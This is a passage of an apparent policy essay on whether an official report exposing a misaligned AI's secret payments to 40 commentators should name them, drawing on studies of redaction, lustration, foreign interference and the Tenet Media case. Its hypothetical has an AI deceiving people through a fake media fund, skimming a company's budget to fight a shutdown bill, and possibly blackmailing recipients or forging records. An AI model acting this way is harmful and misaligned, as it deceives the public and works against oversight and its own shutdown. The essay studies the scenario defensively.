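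*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether visible redactions make an official account less convincing. The test case was TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. A conspiracy theory holds that a US Navy missile hit the plane by accident and that the government covered it up.

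In spring 2014 the researchers recruited 2,524 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read a short article that described both explanations. Software then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group read three government documents that supported the official account: a radio transcript, a summary of the radar evidence and the conclusions of the crash report. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added only over blank space, so both groups could read the same words. A control group read old recipes.

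Participants then rated how likely five statements about the crash were to be true. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 6, where a higher score meant stronger belief in the conspiracy. They also counted how many people scored above the midpoint. In August 2015 they repeated the experiment with 2,515 new participants. This time they told the people who saw black boxes that the government had removed material to protect aviation safety and national security.

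| Experiment and measure | Recipes | Complete documents | Documents with black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no reason given: average score | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| 2014, no reason given: above midpoint | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| 2015, reason given: average score | 2.64 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 2015, reason given: above midpoint | 29% | 20% | 24% |

In 2014 the black boxes reduced the documents' effect on the average score by about 70%, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In 2015 they reduced it by about half. Giving a reason may have helped, but the experiments took place more than a year apart with different people, and neither compared boxes with and without a reason. The boxes did not have a reliably larger effect on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, so a disclosing body can't assume that only habitual conspiracy theorists will mind.

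The effect was small, though, and the redacted documents never did worse than the recipes, so these results give a disclosing body little reason to publish nothing rather than a redacted report. The boxes also hid no names. Readers may understand why a name was removed more easily than why there is a gap in the radar evidence, and a body that writes "Commentator A" leaves no visible gap. But Nyhan and colleagues expected redactions that hide real text to have a larger effect.

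The result is harder to apply to the choice between naming and shielding, because belief in a Flight 800 conspiracy is mostly non-partisan and none of the documents accused a person whom the participants admired. The experiments measured a drawback of visible redaction without testing what happens when a report names somebody's favourite commentator.

### Taking away the threat of blackmail

Anyone who holds a secret list of recipients can threaten to expose the people on it. The political scientist Monika Nalepa has studied a similar problem in formerly communist countries, where the secret police had kept files on their informers. Some former informers went into politics, and anyone who had kept their files could demand favours for staying silent. Such files can remain in private hands for a long time. In February 2016, a file on Lech Wałęsa, the dissident who became Poland's president,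 turned up in the home of the late general who had run the communist security services. Wałęsa has denied being an informer.

Some new democracies used lustration, which means checking public figures against secret police files and revealing who collaborated. Nalepa argues in *After Authoritarianism* that disclosing these secrets makes it harder for members of the old regime to extort concessions from politicians, who are then freer to do what their voters want.

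Publishing the names would prevent anyone from blackmailing the recipients by threatening to reveal the payments. A misaligned AI that is still running would have its own list of recipients. It could threaten to tell the commentator's viewers who had made the payments unless the commentator kept attacking the bill. The commentator might learn the truth only from that threat, and would then have something to fear despite having done nothing wrong. An employee who had copied the developer's transcripts could make the same threat. An official report without names might make the threat more effective, because it would prove that the payments happened and prompt reporters to look for the recipients.

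The comparison with informers is limited because informers usually knew what they were doing. An unwitting commentator has a sympathetic story and can end the threat of blackmail by telling it first. Blackmail is a greater danger for recipients who had suspicions and kept taking the money, and for officials who can grant valuable favours. Naming also protects only the people on the published list. The AI could still blackmail a recipient whom investigators had missed, or forge records about somebody it never paid. Forgery would be less useful if people believed the list was complete, since the forger would have to explain why investigators had found nothing.

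Governments don't always want to reveal this kind of secret. In *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, Nalepa and Sonin (2020) mathematically model an incumbent who can open files that show whether an opponent is compromised. Opening them would force a compromised opponent out and make blackmail impossible, but the incumbent may prefer to keep them closed because an opponent who might be compromised is easier to beat. They found support for the model in data from post-communist Europe. A governing party might have the same motive if an AI had paid "several opposition politicians". It could present withholding the names as fairness while every opposition politician remained under suspicion.

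### Suspicion of everyone else

When a report accuses an unnamed member of a group, people may suspect the whole group, as they did with Canada's MPs. Something similar had happened in Australia a few months earlier. In his annual public speech on 28 February 2024 (Burgess 2024, *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024*), Mike Burgess, the head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, described a foreign spy unit whose members posed as consultants and recruiters, sometimes from an invented company called Data 31. He said that several years earlier the unit had recruited a former politician, who "sold out their country, party and former colleagues" and proposed bringing a prime minister's relative into contact with the spies.

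Burgess wanted Australians to recognise such approaches and the spies to know that ASIO had found them. Neither aim required naming the politician, but many people immediately wanted the name. Joe Hockey, a former treasurer, demanded that Burgess provide it, arguing that otherwise everyone who had ever served in politics was "impugned", according to The Nightly's *Calls to name former politician who ‘sold out’ Australia to foreign spies*. Peter Dutton, the opposition leader, complained of "a cloud hanging over everybody else". He also bet, without offering evidence, that the culprit was a former Labor politician from New South Wales with links to China, as Giannini and Ikonomou reported in *Guessing game over turncoat pollie, no 'treason' charge*.

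Dutton's guess pointed to a fairly small group. Two former Labor politicians linked to Chinese donations in earlier scandals told reporters they were sure Burgess did not mean them. Others denied it off the record, according to Knott's *ASIO boss ignites political firestorm by refusing to name ex-MP* (2024). The son of a former prime minister revealed that suspicious Chinese operatives had approached him in 2017 and that he had reported them. Burgess later indicated that this was a different case.

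Burgess said he had refused to name the former politician partly because ASIO did not want the spies to work out how it had caught them, and partly because the politician was no longer a security concern. James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, thought it would be unfair to name someone who wasn't facing charges. That argument is stronger for an unwitting recipient, who has done nothing that could lead to a charge. The Nightly's *‘Who the f--- does this bloke think he is?’* reported that by Friday Dutton had accepted Burgess's decision, though he still worried about the suspicion.

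Over the following days Burgess released a few more details. The politician had been recruited before 2018, while serving in parliament, according to RNZ's *Ex-Australian politician accused of helping international spies was recruited while serving* (2024). Burgess would not say which parliament. Details like these clear some people but increase suspicion of those who still fit. Burgess denied smearing anyone and thought he had raised awareness. Scott (2024), an adviser at the Australian National University's National Security College, thought speculation about the politician's identity might have obscured Burgess's message.

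In the same speech, Burgess described a conference abroad where the spies had targeted Australian academics and political figures. Some of those caught up in the scheme knew they were working for a foreign intelligence service. Others didn't know, and ASIO helped them get out. The public demanded the name of the politician who had "sold out" the country, and the unwitting people attracted far less attention. As in Canada, the accusation of betrayal probably did more than the missing name to start the hunt. But if an AI had deceived 40 commentators, their viewers would still have reason to ask who they were.

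Naming all 40 would clear other commentators only if people believed that investigators had found everyone the AI paid. If investigators had traced only two of the AI's fronts, the list would omit commentators who took money from a third front as well as those who took none. The disclosing body would have to publish how much of the AI's spending it had traced, so that readers could judge how much a name's absence means.

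## Why named recipients and their allies may deny the AI's role

A named commentator may reject the finding that an AI was paying them, even if the disclosing body has sound evidence and accurately states that they never knew. How much harm this does depends on who else rejects it.

### From a name to a denial

On the day the account appears, viewers learn that a machine fooled the commentator for a year. Sponsors may pause their deals. The company whose budget the AI skimmed may ask for its money back, and a regulator may ask why the commentator never met the fund's founder.

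The commentator could respond in four ways, only the last of which denies the AI's role. They could accept the finding and correct what they told viewers. That means publicly admitting they were fooled, and a lawyer might warn them that the admission would help whoever wants the $360,000. They could stay silent, which many viewers would take for guilt. They could agree that the AI paid them but insist that it had no effect on the show. Or they could say that the story about the AI is false and point to the contract as evidence that a media fund sponsored them.

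A named commentator can deny the AI's role at little risk, because their own records support the denial. Denial also spares them the duty to correct the record, since by their account nothing needs correcting. It hurts them only if better evidence appears later and their audience believes it.

The denial may also be sincere. Someone who has exchanged friendly emails with the fund for a year may find it hard to believe that the fund was fake, or may still suspect that a human was behind it. A commentator with these doubts might change their mind after reading the logs, but one who denies the finding because they can't bear to be the person it describes probably won't. Outsiders will struggle to tell which reason is behind a denial.

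The commentator's allies include politicians who went on the show and campaigners against the shutdown bill. If they accept the finding, their opponents will say that an AI funded the campaign. That claim would be partly true, and it would hurt people who took no money. Defending the commentator protects the whole group. The allies also know that the commentator held these views long before the money arrived, so they may sincerely believe the accusation is a smear.

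Most followers can't examine bank records or transcripts, so they rely on people they trust. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students welfare proposals and varied which party supposedly backed them. Liberal students supported even a harsh policy if they thought Democrats favoured it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they thought Republicans did. The students also denied that their party's position had influenced them. Party cues may be weaker here, because whether an AI sent a bank transfer is a question of fact, while support for a welfare policy is partly a matter of taste.

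This chain of events could stop at any point. Many named people may admit what happened, and their allies may decline to defend them. But a disclosing body that names 40 people should expect some denials. If each person had only a 10% chance of denying the AI's role, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one denial would be 1 − 0.9^40, or about 98.5%. In practice they would watch each other, so denials would probably cluster. The deniers might also get more attention than the people who quietly accepted the finding.

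### Why people reject embarrassing evidence

Psychologists often attribute this kind of denial to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The commentator considers themselves independent and a good judge of people, and now hears that an AI used their show for a year. They can reduce the discomfort by thinking less of themselves, making an excuse ("it would have fooled anyone") or deciding that the finding is wrong.

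The evidence for dissonance is weaker than its fame suggests. The best-known story of people doubling down after public embarrassment comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues. It describes a small group who expected a flood to destroy much of the world and who supposedly began recruiting with new energy when it didn't come. Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses newly opened archives to show that the group had recruited before the prophecy failed, that it fell apart soon afterward, and that its leader recanted.

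The laboratory evidence is mixed too. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a standard experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion, across 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. Participants' opinions moved towards what they had written. But dissonance theory predicts a larger shift among people who feel they chose to write the essay, and the researchers did not find one. The commentator may plausibly reject the finding about the AI's role to protect their self-image, but nobody can calculate the odds from this research.

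A related explanation is that the evidence threatens the commentator's identity. Their views on AI regulation are central to their job and probably to many of their friendships. If this threat makes people resist evidence, they should accept it more readily when they feel secure about themselves. Nyhan and Reifler (2019), in *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions*, tested this by having some participants first reflect on a value that mattered to them. The exercise had weak and inconsistent effects on their factual beliefs, but showing people the evidence in a graph helped more. This is mildly encouraging for a disclosing body, because publishing a clear chart of payments is easier than making people feel secure.

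The criminologist Lawrence Sherman argued in 1993 that people who think a punishment is unfair, and who refuse to feel ashamed, may respond with defiance and offend more. An unwitting recipient has unusually good reason to think public disgrace is unfair. In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), Tangney and colleagues studied 476 jail inmates and followed many of them after release. Inmates who were prone to guilt, meaning that they felt bad about particular acts, were less likely to reoffend. Proneness to shame, meaning feeling bad about oneself, went with more reoffending when it led people to blame others, and otherwise seemed to go with less.

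Inmates are very different from commentators, and the study couldn't establish that shame caused anything, but the distinction between shame and guilt is still useful. The commentator has no particular misdeed to feel guilty about or apologise for. They are left feeling foolish, and blaming the investigators is one way to get rid of that feeling.

None of this means that publishing evidence makes followers believe the opposite. The fear of such a "backfire effect" comes largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which a correction about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction seemed to strengthen conservatives' belief that the weapons had existed. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested for the effect with more than 10,000 participants and 52 political issues. They chose issues on which people were likely to be stubborn, and found no reliable backfire.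 On average, people moved towards the facts, including when the facts embarrassed their own side.

But people can change their beliefs without changing their loyalties. During the 2016 US election campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) showed people fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump had made about crime and unemployment. Even his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, while their opinion of Trump stayed about the same. If the commentator's viewers behaved similarly, some would accept that the AI had paid for the show and keep watching. That would be a fairly good result for the disclosing body, which needs viewers to believe the finding but not to abandon the commentator.

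### How partisans judge outside help

There is better evidence on how people judge secret help from an unwelcome source. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) surveyed 2,948 US adults in March and April 2018. Everyone read a hypothetical scenario in which the candidate favoured by a foreign country won the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was China, Pakistan or Turkey, whether it preferred the Democrat or the Republican, and what it did.

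One group read that the country had endorsed a candidate. Another read that it had also threatened to rethink its economic and military ties with the United States if the opponent won. A third group read about an active operation, which could be giving a campaign $50 million, spreading embarrassing truths or lies about the opponent, or hacking voting machines. A comparison group read that a rumour of a plot was false and that the country had stayed out of the election.

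Only 5% of the comparison group disapproved of the country's behaviour. Tomz and Weeks (2019), in *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, reported how much higher disapproval was in the other groups:

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and made a threat | 52 |
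| Spread embarrassing but true information | 75 |
| Spread lies | 81 |
| Hacked voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

Condemnation also depended on who benefited. Among Democrats, disapproval rose 53 points when the country endorsed the Republican but only 26 when it endorsed the Democrat. For threats, the increases were 71 and 38 points. Republicans showed much the same bias toward their own candidate. The bias persisted even when the country gave money or tampered with votes, though almost everyone objected to both.

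The bias also affected how much damage people thought the interference had done. Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when endorsements or threats favoured the Republican, but barely moved when the same acts favoured the Democrat. By analogy, viewers might think an AI had corrupted public debate if it funded the other side's commentators, but see little harm if it funded their own.

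Secret money was the least popular form of foreign help in Tomz and Weeks's survey experiment, so an AI that secretly pays commentators would probably find few defenders. But participants were judging the country, and a commentator's fans could condemn the AI as strongly as anyone while insisting that it never paid their favourite. The experiment did not test this kind of denial. *Online Appendix for "Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention"* reports that some participants read that there was a 50%, 75% or 95% chance that the named country was responsible. Every version still said that some foreign country had carried out the operation, so the survey measured only how people judge interference that they accept as real.

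Tomz and Weeks came closer to that step in 2023, with experiments in a nationally representative survey that they summarise in University at Buffalo's *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*. This time participants judged the candidate. They read about a presidential candidate who asked a foreign country for an endorsement, political advertising or an investigation of the opponent, sometimes promising a favour in return, such as a trade deal. The researchers compared support for this candidate with support when the scenario mentioned no such request.

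When the candidate had definitely asked for help, 73% of Democratic voters and 76% of Republican voters still preferred their own party's candidate. Some of the rest would have preferred the other candidate even without the request. Voters who withdrew their support because of the request saw the candidate as less ethical, less competent and further from their own views. Most were swing voters, but some were members of the candidate's party. Tomz and Weeks think there were enough of them to decide a close election.

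In other versions, party leaders defended the request or questioned whether it had happened, and the opposing side then replied. Both tactics reduced the punishment even after participants heard the reply. This is the best experimental evidence for the allies' part of the chain. A politician who disputes the finding about the commentator can expect this to help somewhat, at least with people on their own side.

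However, these candidates knowingly sought foreign help, whereas the commentator answered a letter from a media fund. If three-quarters of partisans stick with a candidate who solicited a foreign government, followers should find it even easier to forgive someone an AI deceived. The commentator's allies therefore have less need to deny the AI's role, because they can defend the commentator by telling the truth. Followers also have less reason to deny the facts than it might seem, since the voters in the first version stayed loyal while accepting that the request had happened.

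Viewers can also drop a commentator more easily than voters can drop a presidential candidate. A voter who abandons a candidate has to help the other party or waste a vote, but a viewer can switch to another commentator who holds the same opinions. So the loyalty in these experiments may overstate how many viewers would stay, and the commentator may be right to worry about their income even if their allies' cause is safe.

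### A Russian-organised rally in Florida

In 2016 Russian operatives posed as American activists and used a Facebook page called Being Patriotic to organise rallies in Florida for Donald Trump. A woman who ran a local pro-Trump page posted their details of one rally, apparently without knowing who had written them. CNN's *Tracking Down Americans Duped by Russian Trolls* (2018) shows a reporter confronting her in February 2018, a few days after US prosecutors announced charges over the operation.

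She told CNN that it was fake news and part of a cover-up, then said that she didn't care whether Russians had been involved and that it was the least important thing. When the reporter kept asking, she said that the organisers were not Russians and that she had nothing to do with Russians. She argued that she knew the people who had been with her and that they were all Trump supporters. This was probably true, but it doesn't contradict the finding, because the Russians had advertised a rally that real Trump supporters attended.

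She also seems to have taken the reporter's statement as an accusation of disloyalty. When he said that the people behind Being Patriotic were Russians, she replied "I don't go with the Russians". The commentator might likewise hear "an AI paid you" as "you worked for an AI", and deny that.

Not all her defenders joined her in denying Russia's role. Townhall, a conservative site, reprinted tweets by the journalist Chuck Ross, who accused CNN of harassing an old lady. But he wrote that she obviously hadn't known she was dealing with Russians, whether or not trolls had targeted her group. He also suggested that she ask CNN why it had covered a "Kremlin-sponsored rally" in New York, meaning a protest against Trump. So he defended her without denying that Russia had organised rallies, and readily brought up Russia's role where it embarrassed CNN. The Root's *'Patriotic' Trump Supporter Finds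 Out She Was Tricked by Russian Trolls* mocked her from the other political side, and ridicule like that gives other people who were tricked a good reason not to admit it.

Another Trump supporter paid by the same operatives reacted very differently. They had phoned him and given him between $500 and $1,000 to build a cage big enough to hold an actress dressed as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform. When the FBI told him who had paid him, he believed it and tweeted a picture of "the cage the Russians paid for". He told CNN that he was really embarrassed, but that the operatives had a beautiful website and nothing about them had looked suspicious. This excuse let him accept the facts and keep his self-respect.

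Several differences could explain why he accepted the finding and she rejected it. He heard it from the FBI, while a television crew surprised her with it. He also had a payment and phone calls to remember, and she had only shared some posts. They may also have had different temperaments. Another organiser, in Miami, had taken no money either and told the Press Herald that she didn't believe in the Russian plot, just as she didn't believe 90% of what she saw on television. Her denial sounds less like shame than ordinary distrust of the news, which a kinder description of her would not have removed.

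### The Chorus creators

The second case involves Democrats, a domestic payer and recipients who knew they were being paid. On 27 August 2025 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on Chorus, a programme for political content creators. According to *Dark Money Invades Social Media* (Heer, 2025), Lorenz described an offer of $8,000 a month to join a secretive effort to strengthen Democratic messaging online. The money came through the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

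The creators knew that Chorus was paying them, but perhaps not which donors the money came from. The Daily Signal's *Left-Wing Dark Money Outfit Accused of Trying to Buy Social Media Influencers* explains that donors to the fund can support such projects without disclosing which ones, so the creators could not have learned from public records whose money it ultimately was. Unlike the commentator, none of them had to accept that their sponsor didn't exist.

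Aaron Parnas, one of the best-known participants, had 4.3 million followers on TikTok. He said in a video that the programme had nothing to do with politics and no control over his content, and that the people attacking him were traditional journalists who felt threatened. Later that day he confirmed to a reporter that he had received $24,000, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Creative Control* (2025). He compared the arrangement to his side jobs tutoring and grading essays. He also said his followers had mostly dismissed the story, but any who left in disgust might not have told him.

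Brian Tyler Cohen helped found Chorus, so he knew far more about it than an ordinary participant. Mediaite's *Progressive YouTuber Savagely Tears Apart Taylor Lorenz's Report* reported that he read out WIRED's summary, which described payments of up to $8,000 a month to push the party line in secret, and said "Literally nothing in this statement is true". He described Chorus as a scholarship programme that taught creators how to grow. Another named creator, Elizabeth Booker Houston, asked WIRED for a correction and complained that Lorenz had never contacted her, according to Rickey Smiley Morning Show's *Columnist Taylor Lorenz Called Out By Black Activists*. Lorenz was soon publicly denying that she had financial ties to the Sixteen Thirty Fund herself.

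It was soon clear that the money existed. In December 2025 the fund told a congressional committee that Chorus was one of its projects and not an independent legal entity. The creators mainly disputed what the money had been for and whether it had influenced them. PolitiFact reported that the Tenet Media commentators denied knowing about Russian funding and that most said they had kept editorial control. Claims of independence like these are hard to disprove and may well be correct, since a payer who picks people who already agree with it doesn't need to control them.

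The creators' opponents then gave them more reason to be defensive. In March 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) demanded Chorus's contracts, its communications with participants and information about everyone it had invited. The committee had also obtained 50 quarterly reports in which creators certified that they had not used Chorus's resources to campaign for candidates or ballot measures. It listed videos by three named creators as potentially inconsistent with those certificates. The certificates covered only content made for Chorus or with its resources, so the videos may not have broken any promise. But a creator who spoke openly about the programme in August could have been quoted in a congressional letter by March.

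That legal risk would be worse for the commentator. Participants in Chorus, a domestic programme, could defend it as ordinary training, but few people would defend a secret payment from a misaligned AI. The commentator could admit the money and deny the influence, as Parnas did, but would then have to acknowledge a much stranger and more embarrassing sponsor. Or they could attack the investigators, as defenders of both the Florida woman and the Chorus creators attacked the reporters. People can respond this way whatever the evidence, and it is most useful to those who have no better response.

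### If the AI had paid both sides

Suppose the AI had paid 20 commentators who oppose the shutdown bill and 20 who think it doesn't go far enough. Tomz and Weeks found that people judge interference more harshly when it helps their opponents. With a balanced list, nobody could say the AI had worked only for the other side, and nobody would need to defend their own side against that charge. If the same bank records identified all 40 people, an ally who called the records fake would also give up the chance to use them against the opposing 20. Party leaders might then prefer to say nothing, which would remove the encouragement that reduced punishment in the 2023 experiments.

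But each of the 40 would still face embarrassment, lost sponsors and possibly a demand for repayment. Naming people from both camps gives allies less reason to deny the finding, but it does little to change the named person's own reasons. Followers can also believe the records about their opponents while making an exception for someone they like. If both camps feel equally humiliated, they may both blame the investigators.

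The Russian operation offers weak evidence on this. Davies (2018) reported from the indictment that after the 2016 election it organised simultaneous New York rallies for and against Trump, and CNN found that it had also tried to infiltrate Black communities. The Florida woman called the story false days after that indictment became public, so if she had heard that Russia had used Trump's opponents too, it did not persuade her. Ross used the same news to attack CNN. On the left, Micah White, one of the original organisers of Occupy Wall Street, said he believed Russian trolls had contacted him in 2016. But accepting this did him little political harm, because many people on his side already blamed Russia for Trump's victory. The operation also mostly favoured Trump, so it doesn't show how people would react to an even split. FTX's donations went to both parties as well, but campaign filings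 had already shown who took them, so recipients could hardly deny the payments.

People may also disagree about whether a list is balanced. If it named 20 famous opponents of the bill and 20 obscure supporters, the opponents would not consider it even. Positions on AI don't necessarily follow party lines, so if most of the 40 happened to be Republicans, many people would treat the list as partisan even though the AI had funded both sides of the debate over the bill.

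Neither of Tomz and Weeks's studies included a payer who helped both sides, an unwitting recipient, or an AI. Researchers could fill much of this gap with an experiment in which participants read a report that an AI had secretly paid a commentator they follow. The report could vary whether the other recipients it named came from one camp or both. Some participants could also read a denial by the commentator, others an admission, and others a politician's defence. Another version could replace the AI with a foreign government or a billionaire, to test whether people find an AI payer harder to believe in. The researchers would need to ask separately whether participants believed the AI had sent the money and whether they would keep watching, because someone can easily believe it and still watch.

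## Describing recipients as victims rather than collaborators

When a reporter told the Florida woman who had advertised a rally, she seems to have heard an accusation of disloyalty. A disclosing body can try to avoid giving that impression by calling unwitting recipients "victims", which is the kindest word for them.

### Arguments for the word

If the AI invented a media fund and a wealthy founder to win the commentator's trust, "victim" is accurate. Someone who sends a deposit to a fake landlord is a victim of fraud, even if a more careful person would have insisted on seeing the flat. The commentator was also harmed because the AI used their reputation for independence without their consent.

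Calling unwitting recipients "victims" directs blame at the AI that paid them. Readers will ask who deceived the recipients and how, whereas "collaborators" would lead them to ask why the recipients did it. Questions about the deception are more useful to a body that wants the public to do something about the AI.

Describing the commentator as a victim also means they don't have to dispute the report to defend themselves, as they would if they were described as a collaborator. They can agree with all of it without admitting guilt, and their allies can be angry at the AI on their behalf. The man who built the cage for the Russian operatives responded in roughly this way.

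### Arguments against it

A recipient can be both deceived and careless, but calling them a victim makes the carelessness hard to discuss, because mentioning it sounds like blaming them. If the commentator never asked to speak to the fund's founder, a report that presents them purely as a victim may leave that out.

Calling the commentator a victim may also insult the audience. Viewers were misled about the show's independence and received no money, so they may resent a host who received $360,000 claiming to be the injured party. The company whose budget the AI skimmed has an even stronger claim to be called a victim, because it lost the money that the commentator received. If the official account calls the commentator a victim, the company will look cruel for asking for its money back.

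Finally, victims of fraud usually end up poorer, while these recipients were paid. Few people would object to calling a courier who earned $50 from the AI a victim, but the word sounds stranger as the pay goes up, and in the best-documented recent case the pay was enormous.

### The Tenet Media indictment

On 4 September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, prosecutors unsealed charges against two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024) alleged that the pair had sent nearly $10 million through foreign shell companies to a Tennessee firm that made political videos. The firm had posted almost 2,000 videos, which had more than 16 million views on YouTube. The indictment named only the two Russians. It called the firm "U.S. Company-1", its owners "Founder-1" and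 "Founder-2", and its presenters "Commentator-1" to "Commentator-6".

According to prosecutors, the founders told Commentator-1 and Commentator-2 that the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a private banker in Western Europe. Grigoriann did not exist, and one person was behind both his identity and those of his three supposed representatives.

Both commentators asked about "Grigoriann". Commentator-2 had a call with him and liked the terms, but still wanted to know more about the company. Founder-1 assured him that everyone would have time to get to know each other. Commentator-1 asked for an article or profile in February 2023 and again in April, and received a one-page CV in May. He objected to its mention of "social justice", a phrase that Founder-1 thought might have sounded too liberal to him. In June "Grigoriann" turned up an hour early for a video call set for 5 p.m. Paris time, because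 it was nearly 5 p.m. in Moscow. He searched for the time in Paris and then blamed his calendar. Only investigators could see the search, and people muddle time zones every day, so the mistake would have looked less damning at the time than it does in an indictment.

Commentator-1 agreed to host four videos a week for $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus. Commentator-2 got $100,000 per video. Founder-1 had warned the investor's side that advertising and sponsors would hardly cover such fees, though nothing in the indictment suggests the commentators heard the warning.

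Prosecutors described the founders differently, alleging in the indictment that they had worked with the RT employees to deceive the two commentators and had illegally failed to register as foreign agents. According to prosecutors, Founder-1 had previously made videos for RT under a written contract, and the founders called their backers "the Russians" in private messages. While they waited for a late payment, Founder-1 searched for the time in Moscow. Prosecutors did not charge either founder.

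The names missing from the indictment became public in less than a day. The indictment quoted the firm's description of itself as a "network of heterodox commentators", and reporters found the same phrase on Tenet Media's website, above a list of its six presenters, Tim Pool, Dave Rubin, Benny Johnson, Lauren Southern, Matt Christiansen and Tayler Hansen. Tenet's presenters confirmed the match in statements that Wednesday, Courthouse News reported. The founders were Lauren Chen, a Canadian commentator, and her husband, Liam Donovan.

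Reporters also overstated how far the indictment cleared the influencers. Prosecutors alleged in it that the founders had deceived Commentator-1 and Commentator-2 about the investor, but wrote little about what the other four believed. ABC News noted that only some of the influencers had allegedly received false information, but its headline, *Right-wing influencers were duped to work for covert Russian influence operation*, made no such distinction. Czopek (2024), in *The DOJ says a US media company promoted ‘Russian interests.’*, wrote that the indictment described all six as unaware of the Russian money. They may well have been unaware, but prosecutors hadn't said so. The partial exoneration spread to the whole group, much as an accusation against a few politicians in Canada had spread to all of them.

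### The first statements

Czopek collected what the six said over the following days, and none of them called the Russian story false. Johnson wrote that the indictment made clear that he and other influencers "were victims in this alleged scheme". Rubin also called the six victims and said he had known nothing. Pool was more guarded, writing that "should the allegations prove true", he and the others had been deceived and were victims. He also called Putin a scumbag. Pool didn't reject the allegations even though they were awkward for him, since two weeks earlier he had called Ukraine an enemy of the United States and argued for apologising to Russia.

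The other three put less emphasis on being victims. Hansen said the allegations were a complete shock. Southern said she had known nothing about them and had done nothing wrong. Christiansen talked about the indictment for two hours on a live stream and said that where Tenet got its money was not part of his daily work.

The prosecutors used the word "deceive". The commentators used the word "victim" and said that the FBI, which was contacting them at the time, had used it too. Johnson said the bureau had told him he was the victim of a crime. Pool and Christiansen said it had asked to interview them as possible victims, and Pool promised to help.

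At first, the gentle treatment seemed to work much as its supporters would hope. The commentators blamed Russia, and others on their side of politics blamed Chen. Blaze Media fired her, YouTube removed her channels, and she and Donovan lost the right to work in the United States.

Critics thought the commentators had been treated too leniently. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (2024) criticised them for trivialising legitimate concerns about what they knew and presenting themselves as victims. But the researchers judged that the commentators' informed complicity was limited, and they found no evidence that Tenet's launch had made the commentators' own podcasts more pro-Russian. Those podcasts had already carried an unusual amount of pro-Russian material, which is probably why Russia chose their hosts.

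The commentators also did fairly well afterwards. In September 2024 Johnson had 2.39 million YouTube subscribers, Rubin 2.45 million and Pool 1.37 million. *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* (St. Denis, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they had six million, 3.2 million and 1.4 million respectively. Many things affect subscriber numbers, so this doesn't show that the word "victim" protected them, but it makes the word harder to defend to anyone who expects a victim to have suffered.

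Many of their followers may never have heard the finding in any wording. When the Canadian network surveyed 1,220 adults in late September 2024, about a quarter knew of the case. Many people who recognised the influencers had not heard about the Russian money, and many who had heard about it did not recognise the influencers. However carefully a disclosing body chooses its wording, that wording may not reach a commentator's audience unless the commentator repeats it.

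### The reversal

On Christmas Day 2025 Chen announced that she was back in Nashville. She thanked Joe Rittenhouse, a State Department adviser who had worked on Donald Trump's campaign, for "moving mountains" to arrange it, according to The Bulwark's *Trump Admin Scores Visa for Founder of Russian Propaganda Outlet*. Rittenhouse wrote that he was happy to "help correct the wrongs of the past administration".

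CJR's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026) recounts that Chen then toured right-wing podcasts. She said that the allegations were untrue and that the Biden administration had targeted Tenet for its politics. Pool now defended her, saying in a video that "this was a scam the whole time" and claiming that Democrats had made it up to smear Trump's supporters before the election. Johnson and Rubin don't seem to have gone as far. The Bulwark described all three men as still claiming to be victims of Chen's company. St. Denis wrote that the better-known men had pleaded ignorance at first and later complained that the Justice Department had treated them unfairly.

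At least one recipient whom investigators had treated as a possible victim ended up denying the whole finding. This counts against the hope that recipients who are described kindly will keep accepting the finding. The kind description may even have made it easier for Pool to change his position. He had cast himself as a victim of Russia, and he could keep that role by blaming the Democrats instead. He had no confession to withdraw, and his first statement had depended on the allegations proving true.

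The allegations were never proved, which is one of several other explanations. The two Russians are still at large and nobody has tried the case. Former federal prosecutors told CJR they found it strange that Chen and Donovan faced no charges, and a few wondered whether the evidence was too weak. CJR's article called it unlikely that the couple were innocent, given their messages about "the Russians". But a trial would have let their lawyers challenge those messages in public, and it would have been much harder to call a conviction a scam.

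The change of government in January 2025 probably mattered more. The officials who had made the finding were gone, and one of their successors was publicly saying that Chen had been wronged. The new administration also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Pool could now reject the finding with little fear that the government would contradict him, and his side of politics was more likely to reward him for it.

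Fear of prosecution may also explain why the commentators initially accepted the story. In September 2024 the FBI wanted to interview several of them, and calling yourself a victim is prudent when agents are deciding whether you are a suspect. According to St. Denis, Southern wrote in her memoir that her remaining legal worries disappeared when Trump won the election. If the others felt the same, the wording explains less of both their early acceptance and their later denial.

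If prosecutors had described the six as collaborators in the indictment, my guess is that at least some of them would have denied everything on the first day, but we can't test this.

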